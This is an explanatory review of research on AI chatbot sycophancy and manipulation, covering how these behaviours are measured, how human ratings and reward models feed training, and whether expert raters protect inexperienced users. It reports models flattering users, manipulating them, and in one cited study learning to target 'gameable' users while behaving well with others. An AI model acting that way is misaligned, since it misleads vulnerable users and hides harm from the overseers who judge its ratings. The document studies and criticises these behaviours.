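# Who notices flattery and manipulation by AI, and whose judgements shape model training

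## What AI flattery and manipulation are, and how human judgements enter training

AI sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Companies train chatbots and decide whether to release them partly based on people's judgements of their answers. If people approve of flattery without recognising it, their approval can make the next model more flattering. So it matters how well people recognise flattery, and whether some recognise it better than others.

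Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he skipped his sister's birthday dinner because he was tired after work. She has stopped answering his messages, and he wonders whether he did something wrong. The chatbot replies, "It makes sense that you needed rest. Knowing your own limits takes real self-awareness, and the people who love you will come to understand that." One reader finds the reply kind because it was gentle with a man who sounded low. Another finds it flattering because it praises his self-awareness without evidence, predicts how his sister will feel though he has said almost nothing about her, and never suggests that he apologise.

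### What counts as sycophancy

The easiest cases involve a claim that anyone can check. A user writes that Nice is the capital of France, and a model that would otherwise have answered "Paris" agrees. A model should agree with a user who is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement. They label each user claim for validity before grading the reply, with separate labels for claims of faith or value and for private experiences that no outside evidence could settle.

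The birthday reply contains no false claim of that sort. To cover such cases, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, borrowed the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person tries to keep up in company. They define social sycophancy as excessively preserving the user's face. A model can preserve face by affirming what the user did or by holding back a correction the user needs. In their opening example, a person left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, called the intention to clean up commendable.

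Measuring this is harder than checking a factual answer, such as the name of a capital city, because someone has to judge what a fitting reply would have been. Cheng and colleagues used verdicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was at fault. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, also used a test that relies less on crowd verdicts. They gave each model the same quarrel twice, told once from each side, and counted how often it told both tellers they were not at fault. The consumer version of DeepSeek's chatbot did so for 43% of the quarrels. Their other measures, such as softened criticism and warm validation, are more open to dispute, since both can be ordinary tact.

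Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, object to the word "sycophancy" because a sycophant flatters for advantage and a language model has no advantage to seek. They prefer "complacency", a tendency to let the user's input stand unchallenged, and they attribute any motive to developers who gain from contented users. They worry that calling models sycophantic could lead people to try to correct a model's character when they should be looking at what its training rewarded. Most recent research still uses "sycophancy", but only for a pattern in a model's outputs, which meets much of the objection.

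Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours in them by what a reply favours and how openly it does so. A reply can favour the user's position (a claim or an opinion) or the user as a person (abilities, character, feelings). It can do either openly, through agreement or praise, or quietly, through tone, framing and omission. Forty-four of the papers dealt with open agreement on a checkable claim, while only one dealt with quiet deference to a user's supposed abilities.

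They then asked 106 researchers, each with at least one paper on sycophancy or a related topic, to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of these researchers, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. Their average ratings for some of the behaviours were as follows.

| Behaviour of the model | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Changes a correct answer to a wrong one after the user objects | 2.13 |
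| Selects information that supports the user's opinion | 1.75 |
| Gives the user unwarranted praise | 1.74 |
| Affirms the user's feelings whether or not that is appropriate | 1.40 |
| Leaves out feedback that could hurt the user's feelings | 0.39 |
| Uses language that conveys deference | 0.21 |
| Mirrors the user's way of writing | −0.27 |

The experts disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. Single-rater reliability, which measures how well one expert's ratings could stand in for another's, was .184, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Less than a fifth of the variation in individual ratings came from the behaviours; the rest came from differences between the raters and from noise. The average over all 106 experts is very stable (.960), but averaging that many people gives a stable ranking even when individuals disagree widely. The questionnaire may also have caused some of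 the spread. Ratings varied most on items that describe good conduct, such as presenting balanced information whatever the user thinks, and five respondents said they had been unsure about the negative end of the scale. The main findings held however Ye and colleagues treated those five.

Experts rated favouritism towards a user's position about equally sycophantic whether it was open (1.13) or quiet (1.20). But they rated open behaviour towards the person much more sycophantic (1.15) than the quiet kind (0.14, close to neutral). By these ratings, the birthday reply is a mixed case. Its praise for self-awareness is among the kinds of behaviour rated most sycophantic, while its silence about an apology is a kind rated close to neutral.

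How sycophantic a model appears can depend on which behaviour a benchmark measures. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which records whether a model gives way to a factual rebuttal, but the least sycophantic tested on ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues.

Specialists' ratings don't show how replies strike ordinary readers. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) reports that none of the measures it reviewed recorded human perception, even though sycophancy means seeking human approval. To address this gap, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. Across three samples, 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. Statistical analysis narrowed the scale to eight questions in three groups, which were uncritical agreement, obsequiousness ("appeared eager to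 please") and excitement. Readers thought well of excited chatbots and badly of obsequious ones, and had mixed views of uncritical agreement. Chatbots rated as more sycophantic also tended to be rated as more empathetic, so the two readers of the birthday reply may both be responding to real features of it. These participants judged strangers' conversations, however, and praise may look different to the person who receives it.

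### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is the attempt to change what someone believes or does. Honest persuasion gives the person reasons to weigh. Manipulation works by deceiving the person or exploiting a weakness, such as loneliness or a craving for approval. If the man with the angry sister asks whether to pay for the chatbot's premium version, a fair account of its features and price is honest persuasion. A reply such as "you've opened up to me so much, it would be sad to lose that" exploits his isolation. This definition is based on how the influence works and doesn't require intent, so it can apply to software.

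Flattery and manipulation overlap, but each can occur without the other. A model that accepts a user's wrong arithmetic is sycophantic, but it isn't necessarily exploiting a weakness. An invented deadline or a threat manipulates without flattering. A reply that does both may contain no false sentence. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, draw on older research on human flattery to distinguish it from outright deception, because the flatterer exaggerates a partial truth or plays down a fault. Selective evidence similarly uses correct facts to create a false overall impression.

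Legislators have begun to conflate flattery with manipulation. A California bill, SB 1119, defines "excessively sycophantic" behaviour as behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice", which is close to a definition of manipulation. As Ye and colleagues point out, the bill's definition does not specify which behaviours have this effect, and anyone enforcing it would need to know that.

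### Noticing, discernment and resistance

Studies of whether people can cope with flattery often combine two separate outcomes, noticing and resistance. Noticing means recognising that a reply is flattering or manipulative. Resistance means that the reply doesn't change one's beliefs, choices or feelings. The man might think "it's buttering me up" but still feel vindicated and never ring his sister, in which case he has noticed the flattery without resisting it. Or he might take the reply at face value and ring her anyway, out of habit or good manners. Du and colleagues cite experiments in which flattery from a computer raised people's mood and their opinion of the computer even when they recognised the praise as insincere. So asking people only whether a reply seemed flattering cannot show that they resisted it.

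To measure resistance to flattery, researchers need to compare people who received it with people who did not. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an affirming chatbot with a neutral one that presents several perspectives, and two of its studies add a third that challenges the user. If the challenging chatbot were the only comparison, researchers could not tell whether a difference between the groups came from the affirmation or the challenge.

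Discernment is telling flattering or manipulative replies from fair ones, as opposed to growing suspicious of all replies. A reader who calls everything flattery will notice every flattering reply and discern nothing. To separate the two, psychologists use a method that grew out of radar research. Give a reader 100 flattering replies and 100 fair ones, and ask the reader to flag the flattering ones. The hit rate is the share of flattering replies that the reader flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of fair replies that the reader flags by mistake. Discernment is then

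d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.30) is about −0.52 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. The picture behind the formula is that every reply leaves an impression of flattery, stronger on average for the flattering replies but with a good deal of overlap, and that the reader flags whatever crosses a personal threshold. On the usual assumption that both sets of impressions form bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the two averages. A reader who merely lowers the threshold raises both rates and leaves d′ where it was. At d′ = 0 the reader cannot tell the two sets apart.

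Here is an invented case with three sets of results.

| Reader | Flags among 100 flattering replies | Flags among 100 fair replies | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30 | 10 | 0.76 |
| Same novice after a warning about flattery | 50 | 30 | 0.52 |
| Skilled user | 60 | 10 | 1.53 |

After the warning, the novice catches 20 more flattering replies. Researchers who had shown only flattering replies would have counted the warning a success. But the novice also rejects 20 more fair replies, and d′ has fallen because going from 10 to 30 false alarms is a bigger step on the bell curve than going from 30 to 50 hits. The novice has become more suspicious but worse at telling flattering replies from fair ones. Counting correct verdicts would have shown no change, since the total was 120 out of 200 both times. The skilled user catches twice as many flattering replies as the unwarned novice, with no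 more false alarms.

A model can score low on sycophancy because it is generally reluctant to change its answers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models adopted suggested answers to factual questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time, which makes Opus look far less sycophantic. But when the prompt described the source of the suggestion as trustworthy, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. On half of the questions, the suggestion would have corrected a mistake.

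Computing d′ requires a correct label for each reply, and the disagreement among experts shows how hard those labels are to establish. Researchers usually get around this by generating replies to fit known labels. In the later studies by Rehani and colleagues, researchers instructed a chatbot to flatter and agree with the user in one set of conversations and to challenge the user in the other. This makes the labels clear but the replies easier to judge. Replies that divide readers, like the birthday one, tend to be left out, so a good score on these extreme examples may overstate how well someone does in daily use.

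### Literacy, expertise and familiarity

Different kinds of background could make people more discerning, and researchers do not always say which one they mean. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail. Some researchers measure it with right-or-wrong tests, but more often they ask people to rate their own understanding, which measures confidence as well as knowledge. For the problem of agreeable chatbots, Germani and Spitale say this literacy should include an understanding of confirmation bias, an awareness that a model tends to follow the prompt's lead, and ways to phrase prompts that draw out objections, most of which a quiz about neural networks would not test.

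Subject expertise is knowledge of the topic under discussion, which researchers usually infer from a degree, a job or a test in the field. Familiarity is experience with chatbots. People report it as hours or frequency of use, and companies can measure it from their logs. The two can vary independently. A pharmacist who has rarely used a chatbot may catch a false claim about a dose but miss the compliments around it. A teenager who chats with one every evening may recognize its stock phrases, yet think them harmless and be unable to judge the dose.

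Background can also change which replies a person sees. Klem and Peters sent the same prompts to four chatbots through the consumer versions and through the programming interfaces (APIs) that software developers use. Across all their measures combined, ChatGPT-5.3 was socially sycophantic in 81.6% of cases in the consumer version and 63.6% through the API. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 63.8% and 45.4%. The gap was smaller for Gemini 3 Flash and reversed for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. So a programmer who reports less flattery than a casual user may have received less of it.

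### From a judgement to a trained model

OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) after withdrawing a flattering GPT-4o update. The post describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Developers start with a base model, which has learned to continue text, and fine-tune it on ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use judgements of the model's own answers to train it further.

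A judgement can be as small as a user clicking a thumbs-up or a rater picking the better of two answers to the same request. In a well-known dataset from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers as if they had written the request themselves. Users, paid raters and specialists can all supply such judgements.

People cannot rate the enormous number of answers that a model writes during training, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict their verdicts. It gives each answer a score r, and the standard way to fit the scores is to assume that

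P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If 60 out of 100 raters prefer the gentle birthday reply and 40 prefer one that suggests an apology, the formula scores the gentle reply higher by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41 points. That number doesn't show who the 40 were or what they had noticed.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training program adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users, and the weights on those signals shape the resulting model. The procedure does not treat flattery separately, so if flattering answers score higher, the model will write more of them.

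In Ye and colleagues' survey, 88.7% of the experts agreed that learning from human preferences is the main cause of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues told models that only an independent grader, and not the user, would see the answer, but the models still followed the user's false beliefs about as often as before. They conclude that some sycophancy on factual questions comes from models giving too much weight to claims in the prompt. Human feedback could have created that habit, but the result is evidence against the idea that models adjust each answer to please their audience.

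People also judge a model before its release. OpenAI runs a candidate model through fixed sets of test questions and safety checks. Experienced staff act as expert testers, talking to the model to look for faults that the automated tests miss. The company then runs an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model and comparing its thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the old one. A person who approves of a flattering reply can thus influence what a model learns and whether the company releases it.

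Current training uses both ratings and companies' written descriptions of how a model should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec has had a section against sycophancy since February 2025, and OpenAI includes following the document among the things its reward signals should capture. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lists flattery alongside manipulation as corrosive. Ye and colleagues found that neither document clearly covers subtle forms of these behaviours, such as slanted framing and omitted objections.

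To apply written criteria at scale, developers use AI judges, language models that grade another model's answers against a rubric. These rubrics can reintroduce flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 that would make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers, and found respectable ones such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against rubrics that stressed these values and against matching rubrics that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, stressing the values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. Values picked at random increased such agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Because the experiment used one small model and values selected for the purpose, it shows how rubrics could introduce flattery but provides little evidence of how often they do.

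People are still involved when an AI does the judging, because someone has to check its judgements. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked the AI judge that measured sycophancy in their study against human labels on 299 answers, and it matched the majority label on 275. Three of the paper's authors supplied those labels, and they know far more about sycophancy than most chatbot users do.

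## The argument that feedback misses harm to inexperienced users, and the rival views

If the people whose judgements shape a chatbot know more about AI than most of its users, their ratings may miss harm that they would never suffer themselves. The argument for this has four premises.

1. People who know AI better notice flattery and manipulation more.
2. The people whose judgements reach training know AI better than most users do.
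3. Harm falls mainly on people who do not notice.
4. A rating can penalise only what the rater meets and dislikes.

The conclusion is that training penalises harm to inexperienced and vulnerable users too lightly. A harmful reply loses less reward than it would if its score reflected all its effects on the people who receive it.

Suppose an experienced user has also missed a family dinner. She gets the same compliment about self-awareness as the man in the birthday example, followed by a useful tip about what to write to her brother. She recognises the compliment as padding, skips to the tip and clicks thumbs-up. The man believes the compliment and never rings his sister. He doesn't click thumbs-down, because he liked the reply. Both users appear satisfied in the ratings, which don't record the quarrel that follows.

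The premises are in tension, though, because raters who notice flattery more than most people do might be expected to mark it down more, which would make training stricter. Premise 4 addresses this: an experienced user who notices the compliment isn't harmed by it, so she has little reason to mark it down. Her rating would reflect the harm to inexperienced users only if she disliked the compliment for her own sake or thought about who else might receive it.

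The conclusion could also be true because raters know no more about AI than anyone else, so many of them approve of flattery without noticing it. In that case the remedy would be better-informed raters, whereas the four-premise argument supports hearing more from the people at risk.

Inexperience and vulnerability are also different things. A retired nurse with a close family may be in little danger from a chatbot even if she has never used one. A programmer may know exactly how language models work and still be harmed by one during a manic episode. The argument explains that harm only if his illness stops him noticing what the chatbot is doing, not if he notices and is swayed anyway.

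### The rival views

Some researchers accept that knowledge helps people notice flattery and manipulation, and conclude that everyone should have more of that knowledge. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, draw on persuasion knowledge theory, which holds that people resist influence once they recognise an intent to persuade them. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, object that detectors and disclaimers treat people as passive recipients, and would rather teach people how training makes a model persuasive. One advantage of teaching is that someone who has learned to recognise flattery can do so with any chatbot, whereas a less flattering model helps only the customers of the company that makes it. Teaching also leaves users to decide for themselves what to believe.

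This view changes premise 3 by treating "people who do not notice" as a group that teaching can shrink. It holds only if knowledge causes people to notice. If experienced users notice more because they were already sceptical, teaching the same facts to a trusting person may do little. It also requires that people who notice then resist, which *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) disputes, as its title suggests. Flattery may not set off the defences that persuasion knowledge theory describes, because a salesperson pushes a customer towards something, while a chatbot that tells the man he was right to rest endorses a choice he has already made. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently outside politics, and they want future work to make people more discerning rather than more sceptical in general.

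A less hopeful view is that knowledge offers little protection to anyone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, conclude that "almost anyone can be susceptible", not only people who were already vulnerable. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote "anyone" without the "almost", and denied that the problem was confined to "technologically naive users". Their explanation doesn't depend on ignorance. People like to think of themselves as decent, and an affirming reply confirms this without requiring them to change. Many also think of chatbots as objective, so agreement from one feels like an independent opinion.

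This view denies premise 3, at least if inexperience is meant to identify who gets hurt. The blogger Sean Goedecke questions premise 1 as well. He thinks experienced users are immune only to clumsy sycophancy. A cleverer model would raise an objection that the user can easily answer, so that the user feels open to criticism. If he is right, training on experienced users' ratings could remove crude compliments without removing this subtler flattery.

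But people who are equally easy to sway aren't necessarily equally likely to come to harm. A reply might increase two people's certainty by the same amount, leaving one surer that he was right about a dinner and the other surer that her neighbours are spying on her. So a version of premise 3 could still be true, in which harm depends much more on a person's situation than on what the person notices.

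OpenAI drew a different lesson from its flattering GPT-4o update, which it had withdrawn. It wrote in May 2025 that some expert testers had sensed something wrong before the launch, and that it should have given their concerns more weight against the favourable results from users. The argument for trusting such judges is that a user may click thumbs-up while still enjoying the compliment, whereas a trained judge has no personal stake in the answer, knows the company's written standards, and reads enough replies to spot a habit a single user would miss.

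On this view, it is a strength that the people who shape training know more than most users. This changes premise 4, because a trained judge can penalise a reply for breaking a standard or for what it might do to somebody else, whether or not she dislikes it herself. But she has to be looking for the right problem. OpenAI had not explicitly made sycophancy part of its hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The company also planned to let interested users try some models early. These volunteers probably know chatbots well, so they could widen the gap that premise 2 describes.

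Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, accept premise 2 but think the problem goes beyond who gives feedback. Feedback features collect one person's reaction to one answer. They don't let users discuss their reactions, and they leave out everyone who hasn't used the chatbot. The sister in the birthday example has a stake in the reply but no way to rate it. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that recruiting more raters, and more varied ones, through the same channels "misses the core issue". They want companies to hold a continuing dialogue with affected groups about what these systems are for.

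Their proposal would weaken premise 4, since people could report harm they had seen rather than experienced, and could give reasons. It doesn't depend on premise 1, but it does need somebody in the discussion to have recognised the harm. A brother who has watched a chatbot feed his sister's suspicions could describe that, but a group of contented users might have nothing to report. The groups may also disagree, which Cooper and Zafiroglu regard as a normal part of democratic decision-making, and a developer would still have to decide what to train the model to do.

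The remaining view is that nobody's perception is good enough and that developers should measure what replies do to people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, argue that how often a model uses manipulative tactics does not reliably predict whether it changes people's beliefs or behaviour. If it did, reading the replies before release might be enough. Measuring effects doesn't require anyone to notice them, because an effect can show up even if every participant thought the reply was fair. Premise 1 then matters much less, and premise 4 is no longer an obstacle to the extent that developers act on measured effects instead of ratings.

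Measurement has its own limits. Researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm to study it, so they have to infer large harms from small ones. Akbulut and colleagues also think manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it tries to bypass their reasoning, and a measure of outcomes alone would miss that. Someone must also decide which effects are bad. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ask where appropriate affirmation ends and harmful flattery begins, and who should define such terms. Researchers might find that a reply made the man less likely to ring his sister, but whether that was harmful depends on things they may not have recorded, such as how she has treated him.

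### The objection that skilled raters protect everyone

The strongest objection to the four-premise argument is that one model serves all its users. When a skilled rater marks down a flattering reply, the model becomes less likely to write such replies to anyone. A proofreader helps all of a book's readers in the same way, including those who would never have spotted the mistakes. The rater only needs to dislike flattery, and doesn't have to care about inexperienced users or know that they exist. If she does dislike it, the situation premise 2 describes is good for those users.

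An invented example shows how much this could matter. Raters choose between a flattering reply and a plain one, and 70% of experienced raters prefer the plain reply, compared with 30% of inexperienced raters. The formula that turns preferences into reward scores gives the following results for two panels of 100 raters.

| Panel | Prefer the plain reply | Prefer the flattering reply | Plain reply's score minus flattering reply's |
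|---|---|---|---|
| 80 experienced, 20 inexperienced | 62 | 38 | +0.49 |
| 20 experienced, 80 inexperienced | 38 | 62 | −0.49 |

The panel of mostly experienced raters teaches the model to speak plainly to everyone. If most users are inexperienced, a panel that resembled them would teach it to flatter people. So anyone who wants raters to be more representative has to explain why this wouldn't happen.

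The protection fails, wholly or in part, under any of three conditions:

- The model behaves differently with different users.
- Vulnerable users have different conversations from skilled raters.
- Skilled raters misjudge how much a reply would hurt someone else.

A chatbot's replies can depend on how a person writes, what they have said about themselves and, on some services, what the system has stored from earlier conversations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call users "gameable" if a model can get positive feedback from them by harmful means. They argue that a model trained on user feedback can learn to identify such users and behave well with everyone else. A model can learn this without planning to, as long as training rewards flattery when certain cues are present and punishes it when they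 are absent.

Suppose, in the invented example, that users rate their own conversations and the model can distinguish experienced users from inexperienced ones. The plain reply now scores 0.85 points higher with experienced users, and the flattering reply scores 0.85 points higher with inexperienced users. The experienced users' dislike of flattery no longer helps anyone else. Yet if each group receives the reply it favours, 70 of the first panel's 100 people get the one they prefer, compared with 62 when everyone received the plain reply. A company comparing overall approval would therefore choose the model that flatters inexperienced users.

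Raters who see only their own conversations cannot protect inexperienced users. The company can restore that protection if it also asks skilled raters to judge replies to those users' messages and gives their judgements enough weight.

A model that gives everyone the same answer to the same message could still harm people whose messages are unlike any that skilled raters send. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, report that the risk of chatbots distorting people's beliefs and choices is greatest in personal areas such as relationships, lifestyle and health. Someone who uses a chatbot mainly for spreadsheets will rarely rate a reply to a person who thinks his family has turned against him. The reward model must then extrapolate from other conversations or learn from the ratings of people in that situation, who may like being told they are right.

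The damage from this gap in feedback depends on how well training against flattery on one subject carries over to others. Marking down empty praise for a spreadsheet might make the model less likely to praise a decision to stop speaking to a parent, or it might affect only its responses about spreadsheets. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also point out that some behaviour becomes worrying only when it is repeated. A rater may reasonably see no harm in a single reassuring message, but a lonely user may receive similar messages every night for months.

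Even a rater who sees the right conversation may not know how the reply would affect the user. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) argues that the same advice carries different risks for different people, so evaluators need to know the user's circumstances. Suppose a user mentions eating very little all week and the chatbot praises her discipline. Most raters might find the reply slightly gushing, but it could be dangerous if she is recovering from anorexia.

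A preference vote also doesn't measure how much is at stake. Suppose 95 raters out of 100 find the praise pleasant and vote for it, and 5 vote against it because they have seen what an eating disorder does. The reward formula scores the praise 2.94 points higher than the alternative, and the gap would be the same if those 5 raters had only disliked the punctuation.

Misjudgement can also make raters too strict. Someone who finds warmth cloying may mark down a reply that would have calmed a frightened person. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users defend its validation as a legitimate therapeutic technique. So this condition supports the four-premise argument only where skilled raters underestimate harm to others.

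### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, for example how much companies should protect people from replies they enjoy. The rest is about questions that experiments and usage data can help answer.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Do people who know AI better tell flattering replies from fair ones more accurately? | Their ratings contain information that other people's lack. | Choosing raters for their knowledge of AI gains little. |
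| Does noticing flattery, or learning about it, help people resist it? | Teaching users can reduce harm. | People who notice still need protection. |
| Do the judgements that reach training come mainly from people who know AI well? | Much depends on how well they judge for others. | Ordinary users' approval is the larger concern. |
| Do people approve of flattery that harms them? | Adding more user ratings could make models worse. | User ratings can help correct the problem. |
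| Can training make a model flatter only the users who reward it? | Good average ratings can hide harm to a minority. | Skilled raters' dislike of flattery protects more people. |
| Does serious harm gather in conversations that skilled raters seldom have? | Developers need judgements of those conversations in particular. | Ratings of everyday use cover most of the risk. |
| Can raters predict how a reply will affect someone unlike themselves? | Trained judges can stand in for people who do not notice. | Developers need to measure effects or hear from the people affected. |

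## Whether knowledgeable and experienced users notice more

*Experience as a moderator of the media equation* (Johnson, Gardner and Wiles, 2004) describes an experiment on flattery by computers, which suggested that experienced users are more inclined than inexperienced ones to treat the machine like a person. Most of the users the researchers asked informally expected the opposite, because they thought experienced people would see the machine as a tool.

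A 2004 experiment on flattery by computers belonged to a line of research that tests whether findings about how people treat one another still hold when a computer replaces one of the people. People like those who flatter them, and Fogg and Nass had reported in 1997 that people also like computers that flatter them. *The Media Equation and team formation* (Johnson and Gardner, 2007) reports that the 2004 experiment found this reaction only in experienced computer users. They felt better after the flattery, judged the computer's performance more favourably and tended to believe it was telling the truth.

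The participants are unlikely to have thought the computer was human. People in such experiments usually insist that they would never respond socially to a machine, even when they have just done so. Johnson and Gardner favour an explanation based on attention. A computer uses words, responds to what a person did earlier and does jobs that people used to do, and these cues trigger habits learned from dealing with people. Practice makes a task take less conscious attention, so an experienced user is more likely to follow those habits without thinking. A beginner who is still paying attention to each step is more likely to remember that the compliment came from a program.

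Their 2007 follow-up tested teamwork and contained no flattery. Sixty students at the University of Queensland rated how well six words described a passage from a novel, then ranked 12 objects by their value for surviving in a desert. After each task, a computer showed its answers and let the students revise theirs. The students thought a neural network had produced these answers, but the program had shifted each student's answers by a fixed amount. Some students worked alone, some in a team of people, and some in a team that included the computers, which had cards in the team's colour.

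Across all 60 students, the team arrangements made no significant difference. The researchers then split the students by their answer to one question, a nine-point rating of their own experience with computers. Differences appeared only among the 28 who rated themselves above 6. In this group, students who had the computer on their team rated its information 4.6 on average, compared with 6.1 among those working alone, and their final answers were further from its suggestions. Johnson and Gardner (2005) had already described the same 60 students in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, so the two papers count as one experiment.

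The researchers had predicted that experienced students would follow a computer teammate more, but they followed it less. The researchers attributed this to the "black sheep effect", in which people are harsh towards a member who lets their group down, and counted it as further evidence that experienced users treat computers socially. They rejected the possibility that the students had simply found a computer teammate absurd, because only experienced students reacted. This reason is unconvincing because experienced users may be the ones who think a coloured card is a silly basis for calling a computer a teammate. Finding an effect in only one half of the sample also doesn't show that the halves differ. That requires a direct comparison, which the researchers don't report, and each average for the experienced students comes from only about nine people.

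The follow-up therefore adds little to the 2004 result, which bears only partly on whether people notice flattery. Flattery can improve a person's mood and opinion of the computer even when the person recognises it as empty. Only the belief that the computer was telling the truth comes close to a failure to notice.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to chatbots. Experienced users in 2004 had mostly practised on programs that didn't compliment them. Heavy chatbot users today have read many compliments, and the repetition may have taught them the usual phrases as well as dulling their attention. But researchers can test the explanation. If practised users miss flattery because they respond automatically, they should detect it well when asked to look for it but badly otherwise.

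### How users say they notice

Some users notice flattery without being prompted and describe how they spot it. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, covering the second half of 2025. Stock praise was the easiest sign to spot. Users had learned to distrust replies that opened with "Beautiful" or "Perfect", or that called an ordinary question phenomenal. One user had started scanning past the compliments to find the content, like the experienced user in the earlier example who skips to the useful tip. Skipping the praise saves time, but it doesn't reveal whether the chatbot has also changed its advice to please the user.

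Others could tell when ChatGPT overpraised their writing because they had a fair idea of how good it was. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a startup deliberately proposed weak business ideas, and it supported all of them. Some users pretended to be somebody else to see whether ChatGPT's verdict changed. Others gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and got criticism where ChatGPT had given praise, or compared ChatGPT's answers with books and web searches. Users also noticed ChatGPT reversing itself when they rephrased a question or pushed back.

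Giving a chatbot a deliberately bad idea is a good test because the user already knows the right answer. This requires subject knowledge, while recognising a stock phrase requires only familiarity, and comparing chatbots requires time and access to more than one. The methods also differ in how much they prove. A second chatbot that criticises a plan may be more honest than the first or merely harsher. Some users took closing offers such as "Would you like me to..." as evidence of people-pleasing, but these can be ordinary service, so counting them all as sycophancy will produce many false alarms. Memory is also unreliable. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and blamed the versions after May for agreeing too much, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that OpenAI withdrew its most notorious flattering update in April 2025.

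These posts cannot show how many people fail to notice flattery. Noshin and colleagues found them by searching for 73 words and phrases, including "flattery" and "sycophantic", and someone who takes ChatGPT's praise at face value has little reason to write a post about flattery. About 54,000 people wrote the posts and comments, but the number of users who were flattered without noticing could be much smaller or much larger.

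The researchers also counted words to estimate how common certain themes were, but those figures are shares of the discussion they had collected, and some of their search terms were as general as "letter" and "conversation". They did not measure what the posters knew about AI. They acknowledge that Reddit's users are younger and more tech-savvy than most people, so the posts are evidence that some such people notice flattery, but not that they notice it more often than others do.

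Users also do not always notice flattery by reading a reply closely. One user was sure that a project would succeed because ChatGPT kept saying so, and lost that confidence only when many other people began to describe ChatGPT's people-pleasing. A person with fewer online contacts might have kept believing ChatGPT.

### What students noticed while debugging

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) tested whether people notice sycophancy without being told to look for it. The 24 participants were undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but didn't consider themselves experts. Each student tried to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, with a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1, but the researchers told one to affirm the student's beliefs even when they were wrong. The other had no such instruction and tended to correct mistakes. Students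 first wrote down what they thought was wrong with each program, which gave the chatbots something to agree or disagree with.

Students did much better with the correcting chatbot than with the agreeing one, averaging about 49% versus 5% on a scale where 0% was the original faulty program and 100% was a fully repaired one. Yet when the researchers asked what differences they had noticed between the two chatbots, 12 of the 24 students reported none. Seven described a difference related to sycophancy, for example that one chatbot had reinforced their ideas. The other five mentioned differences such as formatting, tone or depth of explanation. The paper's introduction says 71% detected no difference, but that figure includes these five.

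Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, but gave the correcting chatbot higher marks for suggesting alternatives and felt their program had improved more with it. So some of them noticed the effects of sycophancy without attributing them to the chatbot. One student blamed a poor result on their own uninformed questions. Another thought the agreeing chatbot had offered no alternatives because the questions hadn't been open-ended. A third had been too absorbed in the task to compare the chatbots, which fits the idea that busy people miss signs of sycophancy.

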